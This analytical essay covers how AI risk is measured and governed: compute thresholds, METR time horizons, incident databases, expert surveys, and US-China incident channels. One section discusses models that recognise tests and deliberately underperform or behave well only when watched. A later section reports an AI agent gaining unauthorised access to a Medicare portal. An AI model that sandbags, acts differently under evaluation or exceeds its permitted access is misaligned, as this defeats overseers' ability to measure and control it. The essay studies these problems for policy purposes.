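AI inspectors can estimate the computing power used to train a model, test what the model can do, count reported incidents, or ask experts what they expect. Unlike nuclear inspectors, who can weigh a stock of plutonium, they have no physical material to measure.

| Measurement | What goes in | What comes out | What separates the result from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
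| Training compute | Chips, their speed and their running time | A number of operations | The model's abilities, someone's use of them, and the failure of any defences |
| Capability tests | A model, a set of tasks and often people to compare it with | A success rate or a length of task | Someone's use of the abilities, and the failure of any defences |
| Incident counts | News stories and reports | A list of events | Very little, but many harms never reach the list |
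| Expert judgement | Opinions | Probabilities of harm | The experts may be wrong |

### Training compute

Outsiders usually have to estimate training compute because developers rarely publish it. If they know the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from, they can use an approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are pieces of text, often shorter than a word. For each token, a computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then four more to correct the model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold but well under half of California's.

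The other method is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the running time. An outsider could easily misjudge the share by ten percentage points, which can be enough to change whether California's law appears to apply. Suppose a company runs 25,000 chips for 100 days, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If they average 50% of their top speed, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶ operations and the law applies, but at 40% the total is 8.6 × 10²⁵ and it doesn't.

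Compute is useful as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model. But its link to ability weakens every year as engineers learn to get the same abilities from less compute. If efficiency triples each year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ three years later (10²⁶ ÷ 27), which is below both thresholds.

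METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it. Both views can be right, since spending also buys people and data.

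A training threshold also leaves out the computing power people use to run a model. A model can work on one problem for hours, and a company can run thousands of copies at once. OpenAI's figures on perplexity, the measure its leaders want to use for limits on AI, suggest how much this matters. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40%.

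In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity, even though GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and could do far more. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between the two models came from later stages of training and from letting models reason step by step.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that major abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared once perplexity scores fell below 0.8. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A regulator can therefore use the score to anticipate new abilities, but not to tell whether they will be dangerous. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity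 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus thought perplexity was a much better measure than compute alone, because so much recent progress has come from efficiency.

### Capability tests

Tests are one step closer to harm, because they show what a model can do whatever it cost to build. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

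chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)^*β*]

The number *β* describes how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model has a 50% chance of completing a task exactly as long as its horizon. If *β* is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours has an 80% chance on tasks of about 7 hours. Task length is the time a human would need, and the model is usually much faster.

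*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report, found that public models reached a time horizon of 27 hours in November on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year. If that continues, METR will need tasks of about 270 hours by late 2027, and each professional who does one for comparison will need nearly seven weeks. The older tasks had already become too easy to give reliable results above 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) described one model whose horizon could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

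Software tasks also suit machines unusually well, because a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's results on some tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

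Measurements of real work also give lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing one kind of specialised code. Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI and 9 minutes long inside Google. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

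Part of this gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. That would still leave a gap of a factor of three or four. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues more harshly that METR's tasks are contrived and its human sample is small and biased. METR has acknowledged that its tasks rarely punish mistakes or involve other agents.

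The trend is more informative than the number of hours, since models have clearly improved both on METR's tasks and inside OpenAI. But Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that AI ability has no true scale on which every unit is an equal improvement. Going from 1 hour to 2 and going from 20 hours to 40 are both one doubling, but nobody knows whether they are equal gains in ability, which makes it hard to establish that progress is speeding up.

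To test whether a model would help someone hurt people, researchers can give novices a dangerous kind of task, or a safe imitation of one, and compare those who have AI with those who don't. The research group Active Site did this with 153 people in the summer of 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The participants tried laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models as well as the internet, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced success, to 2.62.

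A study by Scale AI, SecureBio and collaborators found a much larger effect on biology problems solved at a computer, where novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it. Someone who can answer questions about a virus may still be unable to keep cells alive in a dish. The laboratory trial is closer to the invented biological weapon. Its result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025 but is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable.

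### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Pachocki expects models to get better at this and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well.

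Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. Testers will see misbehaviour in 1% of tests (0.2 × 5%), and users will see it five times as often. Writing a working cyberattack in a test proves that a model can do it, but failing to write one proves much less, because the model could be failing on purpose to hide the ability. Safety rules mostly depend on this weaker evidence, because a company that wants to release a model has to show that something dangerous is absent.

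### Who sees the evidence

AI crosses one of Anthropic's thresholds when it has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, and METR has tried to measure nearly the same thing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. Their best estimate was that models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed about 80% of the extra speed to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times, just short of doubling, but the range is too wide to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

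Readers can't check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That is a real concern if acceleration is the danger, but the redactions leave the public to rely on the judgement of METR, which depends on Anthropic for access.

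When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it had ten working days of access for capability testing. It did not try to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

### Incident counts

An incident database records harm that has already happened, or nearly happened. Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020, and its editors group reports about the same event together. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the world's news automatically. The two collections and the main reporting laws use different definitions:

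| Source | What counts | Wrongful benefit refusals | A model that escapes a test but hurts nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Yes | Probably, as a near harm |
| OECD monitor | Harm to health, rights, infrastructure, property, communities or the environment; possible future harm is a "hazard" | Yes, if they violate rights | As a hazard |
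| EU's AI Act | "Serious" incidents that lead to specified harms | Only if they breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights | No |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving frontier models | No | Only in narrow cases, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |

The AI Incident Database listed 149 incidents for 2023 and 233 for 2024, a rise of 56%, according to Stanford University's AI Index. The rise may reflect more harmful AI, more use of AI, or more interest from journalists. If use had doubled in that year, incidents per use would have fallen by 22% (1.56 ÷ 2 = 0.78). Nobody can work out the actual rate because there is no good count of uses.

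News reports are also a poor sample of AI harms. The first deepfake of a politician is more likely to make headlines than the thousandth. A claimant may never learn that software refused the claim, and a company has little reason to publicise its internal failures. Harm reported only in Tigrinya is less likely to reach an English-speaking editor.

An entry can also cover one victim or a whole population. Australia's automated welfare scheme, known as Robodebt, wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund 470,000 debts. The AI Incident Database treats it as a single incident. An editor with a stricter definition of AI might leave it out, because the software averaged people's yearly income and did not learn from data. Omitting that one entry would remove 470,000 wrongful decisions from the record.

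Incident counts are better for finding out what can go wrong than how often it does. Compulsory reporting would help, but only for harms the law names.

### What experts expect

Experts can estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The largest recent attempt to do this for AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

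The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only those of the 24 kinds of risk they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk they rated, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like a worldwide collapse of democracy.

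Assuming governments and companies added no new safeguards, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They rated dangerous capabilities highest, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21% and concentration of power at 18%. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, only five risks stayed above 10%, but none fell below 5%.

These numbers can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how much the risks overlap, which Saeri and colleagues did not ask. An AI system that helps to make a biological weapon, for example, could belong under either of the two highest risks. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but only 10% if they were all different names for the same disaster.

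The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some people nominated themselves, and of 826 who received a trackable invitation, only 20% completed the survey. About 79% of the sample lived in Europe or North America. The participants were specialists in AI risk and did not need a record of accurate forecasting. Earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though their threshold for a catastrophe was 800 million deaths.

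MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for the public, argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years intolerable. This is persuasive if catastrophe means a million deaths, but less clear if it means $100 billion in losses, because financial losses can build up from ordinary crime. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, which would come to $83 billion over five years without any single disaster. The researchers first set the limit at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

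The survey is good evidence that many people who study AI risk are seriously worried about more than one thing, but it can't show that they are right. The ranges published with the averages, such as 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, describe how much the average might change with a different set of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the whole group is mistaken.

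### How far apart the catastrophes are

California's law, the MIT study and Anthropic all use the word "catastrophic", but Anthropic gives no figures, so OpenAI's definition of "severe" harm is the better company threshold to compare. The calculation below takes OpenAI's "thousands" of casualties as 2,000 and its "hundreds of billions" of dollars as $200 billion, the lowest natural readings.

| | California's SB 53 | OpenAI | MIT study |
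|---|---|---|---|
| People | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | Thousands killed or gravely injured | More than 1 million killed |
| Money | More than $1 billion | Hundreds of billions | More than $100 billion |
| Human threshold compared with California's | 1 | 40 times higher | 20,000 times higher |
| Financial threshold compared with California's | 1 | 200 times higher | 100 times higher |
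| Money treated as equal to one casualty | $20 million | $100 million | $100,000 |

The MIT study requires 500 times as many casualties as OpenAI but only half as much financial damage, so neither definition is stricter overall. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different harms on their scale may not be equivalent, and the last row shows how large the mismatch is. Taken literally, the figures imply that a life is worth 200 times more under California's definition than under the survey's.

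An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's definition. In the MIT study it would be "substantial", the middle of five levels, which covers 1 to 99 casualties. A cyberattack that cost $50 billion and hurt nobody would also meet California's definition, but it would fall below OpenAI's threshold. On the MIT scale it would fall between two levels, because "severe" losses end at $10 billion and "catastrophic" ones begin at $100 billion. A reader told that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe therefore needs to know which definition was used.

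### Harms with and without a track record

Some harms from AI can already be counted. Banks and police forces add up fraud losses, courts and auditors find wrongful decisions, and companies log intrusions into their networks. It is harder to work out how much of the harm AI added. Fraud existed before chatbots, so an investigator has to estimate how much criminals would have stolen without them. Welfare agencies also made mistakes before they used software, but an auditor can give the same files to the software and to experienced staff and compare their errors.

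Other harms have no base rate, or past frequency from which to estimate a future one. Nobody has used AI to kill a million people, and no AI system has permanently escaped human control. The absence of such disasters so far is only weak evidence that they are unlikely. If the yearly chance of one had been 53% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, four years without one would still happen about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual statistical standard four years is too short to rule out a chance that high. Hardly anyone believes the chance is that high, but the reasons for doubting it come from knowledge of biology and computers rather than from the record.

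The invented weapon had a 0.1% chance of being used in an attack each year. Showing from experience alone that the chance was no higher would take about 3,000 years without an attack, with the same model in use throughout. Researchers instead have to break the disaster into steps and measure the ones they can. They can test whether a novice succeeds in the laboratory and how often a model's safeguards fail, but they can't measure how many people would want to try or whether they have missed a step.

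### What better measurement could settle

Better tests could answer many of these questions. A new laboratory trial would show whether current models help novices more than the 2025 models did. If Anthropic published the evidence it redacted, perhaps after a delay, other researchers could check whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's research. Auditors could measure the benefits software's error rate within months if the agency let them see its files. Engineers could learn whether perplexity predicts dangerous abilities better than compute does if several laboratories scored their models on the same text.

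More data would narrow the dispute about unprecedented disasters but not end it, because people would still disagree about the steps nobody can observe. Measurement also cannot settle whether a death should be valued at $20 million or $100,000, or whether 50 casualties count as a catastrophe.

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that officials turn to numbers when others distrust their judgement, because numbers let them make decisions without appearing to. On this view, choosing a metric is a political act. For example, a compute threshold exempts a company that builds a dangerous model with little compute, while a limit on how low a model's perplexity can go would restrain whichever company is best at pretraining.

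A metric can have unplanned political effects. METR chose software tasks largely because a computer can mark them. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies then competed for the longest time horizon, and investors studied METR's chart for signs that the boom was ending. No chart of wrongful benefit decisions has attracted similar attention, although they are easier to count and have already harmed many more people than escaped AI systems have.

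Porter's argument applies much more to the choice of what to measure than to the result. Active Site made a judgement about which danger mattered when it chose to study viruses. Once the trial began, people who feared AI and people who dismissed the fear had to accept the same results, 5.2% and 6.6%. Numbers can also help people with little power, since an auditor who has counted 1,000 wrongful refusals is harder to ignore than a claimant who says the software is unfair.

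## Governing AI without an agreed definition

Better data can't settle what a death is worth or how many casualties make a catastrophe, so governments that want common rules must wait for agreement or act without it. They have acted without it before, for example by setting reactor standards while experts disagreed about how many people Chernobyl killed.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained that this can work because people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. One person may want to protect an endangered species because humans have duties to nature, and another because the species might yield a medicine. Both can support the same law without first settling the philosophical argument. People who lose a narrow decision also lose less, because nobody has officially rejected their deepest beliefs.

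Sunstein also described the reverse case, which he called an incompletely specified agreement, in which people share a principle but disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, for instance, but people disagree about whether abortion is murder. Unlike officials who have agreed on an action, officials who have agreed only on a principle don't know whether they agree on what to do until a specific case arises.

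Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), arguing that researchers who worry about present harms and those who worry about the distant future could support many of the same policies. An outside audit, for example, might interest both someone looking for racial bias and someone looking for deception.

### An agency that starts small

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an agency like the IAEA for the most advanced AI. It would inspect projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict the use of some systems. They wanted it to focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to individual countries.

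Governments that define AI risk differently will have trouble writing a mandate for an international agency. Defenders of such an agency can answer that the IAEA's inspections began on a small scale. The IAEA's statute defined nuclear materials but set no acceptable level of nuclear danger. In 1959 the agency took responsibility for checking about three tonnes of uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general inspection rules, in 1961, covered only reactors with a thermal power below 100 megawatts. Governments added larger reactors in 1964, plants that extract plutonium from used fuel in 1966, and fuel factories in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons began to accept inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970.

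Like the IAEA, an AI agency could expand gradually, beginning with the largest data centres and leaving the argument about loss of control for later. But the IAEA's expansion took about fifteen years, which is a long time in AI. Many countries also accepted IAEA inspectors in return for uranium and reactors. The United States could offer advanced chips on similar terms, but it currently prefers to restrict them, and Trump opposes "globalist regulation". The IAEA's history is good evidence against the claim that governments must define the danger first, but it doesn't show why they would join an AI agency.

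### Four risks and a few instruments

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian research organisation, would start with a list of dangers instead of an institution. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary on the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's website, describes the group's proposal. The list has four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and highly autonomous systems that people can't predict or control.

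The proposal has three measures. Governments would give extra scrutiny to models that used roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and had abilities well beyond those of earlier models. Each of these models would be tested for the four dangers before release. Developers would report critical incidents within about 72 hours. The group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, wants governments to use these measures only against the four dangers, so that they do not grow into worldwide regulation of AI.

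GCSP presents these as risks that nobody disputes, but several of the main documents leave some of them out:

| Document | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Mass manipulation | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | No | Only indirectly, through self-improvement |
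| Trump's order of June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No |

Only cyberattacks appear in all five. The agreement on computing power is also looser than the commentary suggests, because the EU's threshold is a tenth of the lowest value in the proposed range.

Governments can agree to list a risk and still disagree about what it means. Chinese officials may fear that manipulation will turn people against the Communist Party, while European officials fear that it will distort elections. One government could see a filter as a safeguard while the other sees it as censorship. The group's instruments can address theft and cyberattacks without resolving this disagreement. For example, two governments can both require a company to report the theft of a model, whatever they fear the thief will do with it. But officials can't test a model for manipulation without deciding what manipulation is. A list that began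 with cyberattacks and weapons would cover fewer risks but be easier to use.

### Shared words and adjustable levels

Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), proposes working on the vocabulary itself. CICIR has links to the Ministry of State Security. 최헌규 (Choi Heon-gyu), a correspondent for the Korean news service Newspim, described Liu's proposal on 30 September 2026, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*.

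Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a fixed red line between safe and dangerous systems. He proposes that China and the United States agree on terms and then adjust the strength of their response as the risk changes. They would need common answers to three questions: how much independent action by an AI system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not need the same industrial policy, and neither would have to share its core technology.

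Nuclear regulators already have a vocabulary of this kind. In 1990 the IAEA helped introduce a scale that rates nuclear events from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident from 5 to 7 about a month after the accident began, as it learned how much radiation had escaped. Governments could use the scale without agreeing on what level of risk would make nuclear power unacceptable.

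The nuclear scale only describes events, but Liu's third question is about when governments should act. The dispute over when to stop a training run has the highest stakes in AI policy, and calling it a matter of vocabulary won't lower them. A company or government in a hurry can also lower adjustable levels, which is the usual argument for red lines. Liu's supporters could answer that the two governments might set the response to each level beforehand and adjust only the rating. This would help, though each government would then have a reason to rate its own incidents low.

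Liu's plan also suits China because it asks American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, on the grounds that many of their best models are closed. The request is fair, but Liu doesn't ask the same of the Chinese state. His institute's ties to an intelligence service will also make American officials cautious about a channel designed there.

### Many rule-makers at once

Polycentric governance has no central authority. Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues used the term in 1961 for American cities, where many overlapping bodies ran the police, the water supply and other services. Dong, whose essay describes risk definitions as a field of competition, applies the idea to AI. Dong thinks a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and would prefer "competitive governance laboratories" that show how well different systems of rules work. Governments would learn from one another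 and check one another's mistakes.

New York copied California's definition of catastrophe, and both states' laws built on frameworks that companies had written for themselves. The EU's rules apply to American developers that sell models in Europe, so a weak law in one place doesn't always free a company from a stricter one elsewhere.

Critics of letting each country set its own rules worry about gaps between those rules and about companies moving to wherever they are weakest. One country's failed policy may also hurt people elsewhere who had no say in it. Defenders can reply that a single global rule might be just as weak, because the least willing government would have to accept it, and that any mistake in it would affect everyone. The New Delhi declaration, which was widely signed but never mentions risk, supports the first point.

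But Dong's laboratories can't learn much from one another unless they record results in the same way. If one country counts every attempted break-in by an AI agent and another counts only those that kill someone, AI in the first will seem far more dangerous. Polycentric governance still needs a few of the common terms Liu wants, though it doesn't need a common theory of danger.

### One channel with two names

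Dialogue between the United States and China is the best current test of whether rivals can cooperate without a shared definition. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The channel did not survive the change of American government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the governments had staffed it. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had then gone more than two years without official talks.

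*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes continuing unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which have held 14 rounds since October 2019. Each institution also published three reports on AI terms. The shortage of definitions in the official agreement is therefore not due to a lack of experts who have worked on them.

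Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume official talks, but their governments had different reasons. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that month that he wanted a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to GCSP. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials at first suspected Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model were hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access. By her account, they came to fear that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. The two governments could both want a crisis channel despite fearing different things, much as Sunstein would expect.

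After Xi's visit to Washington in September, each government published its own account. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version:

| | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
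| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both countries had agreed to use the new name. Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" it. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The ministry continued to use its own wording.

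Using two names may be harmless for now, because "Super Intelligence" still has the old legal definition of AI. But if Congress adopted a narrower definition, China might treat an accident with ordinary software as an AI incident when the United States would not. The word "incident" is already ambiguous. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other.

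### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent gave a few more details in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), each country would promptly alert the other to "serious" incidents involving its own models. The September wording did not limit alerts to serious incidents or to a country's own models. Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", though he also warned against illusions about their differences.

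Trump had already set a limit on sharing AI with China. Asked about it in September, he said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Countries can compare ways of testing a model without sharing the model itself, though people can also learn how to hack from a detailed test of a model's hacking skill.

The Chinese account of Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November no longer mentioned the incident channel. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) also leaves out the Dialogue. In its version of Xi's remark about human control, he refers to "safety risks", whereas Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua with "security risks", probably because *anquan* can mean either. The White House had not released its own account when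 CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails, but Xinhua's account doesn't contain them. According to the same article, Trump said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into a specific definition. That is easier to believe, since the published accounts leave most of the practical questions open:

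| Question | What the two governments have published |
|---|---|
| What makes an incident serious? | No definition |
| Whose systems does the channel cover? | Each country's own models, according to Bessent; nothing about military systems |
| How fast must a warning arrive? | "Promptly", in the American version |
| What must the warning contain? | Nothing |
| Who answers, and what must they do next? | Nothing |

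It is unclear whether "its own models" applies when a criminal in Brazil downloads an open Chinese model and uses it to attack an American bank. The model is Chinese, but the Chinese government may know nothing about the attack. The American and Chinese militaries are also negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so an officer who sees an AI system break into a military network would have to decide which channel to use.

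The two governments have what Sunstein calls an incompletely specified agreement. They accept the principle that each should warn the other, but they haven't agreed on any event that would require a warning.

### What silence would mean

Without an agreed definition, a warning channel between governments could mislead them in a crisis. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that governments may mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. A warning channel should reduce that danger, but only if each government knows what it means when the other sends no warning.

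Suppose Chinese officials trace a cyberattack to an American company's agent, and at first think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would send a warning after 80% of accidents, and would send a false one as cover after 20% of deliberate attacks. A warning raises the probability of an accident to 80%. If no warning comes, the probability falls to 20%:

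0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%

Now suppose Washington uses a narrower definition of "serious" and therefore sends a warning after only 40% of accidents. Silence is then much weaker evidence of an attack, and the probability of an accident is

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.8) = 43%

Chinese officials who don't know about the narrower definition will still think there is an 80% chance that the attack was deliberate, when the correct figure is 57%. The numbers are invented, but the error would always be to overestimate that chance, so a channel with mismatched definitions can make an innocent government look guilty.

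Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing body informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both countries find them useful. But China suspended the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings would give officials a chance to settle definitions in calm periods, but they can't ensure that the two countries will talk during a crisis.

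### The agent in the Medicare portal

A breach in Australia shows how much depends on the definition of an incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mentions. The portal held data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister said its direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

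Would anyone have had to report it? The main rules give different answers:

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | The Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | Probably not reportable |
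| EU's code of practice | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days for such a breach | Arguable |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or from stolen or altered models; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Almost certainly not reportable |
| China's cybersecurity rules | Incidents above a set size on networks in China | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Not reportable |
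| US-China channel | "Serious incidents" | "Promptly" | Unclear, and the channel did not exist in June |

EU law comes closest to requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion. The AI Act's duties for the most capable models apply to OpenAI because it sells such models in the EU, but a minor intrusion in Australia doesn't fit any of the listed harms well. EU law on fundamental rights would probably not protect an Australian agency's records. OpenAI has also signed the code of practice, which specifically mentions cyberattacks, so it would have had to argue that this one was not serious. The European Commission could not yet punish a developer for failing to report, because its power to enforce these duties only began on 2 August.

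California's law is much narrower than its reputation suggests. GCSP describes it as covering theft of model weights and loss of control, but it covers them only if they cause death or bodily injury. An agent that entered the records of an entire population without hurting anyone would not qualify. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, provided this materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. To apply this exception, investigators would need evidence of how the agent behaved towards OpenAI as well as towards the portal. New York's 72-hour rule does not take effect until 2027.

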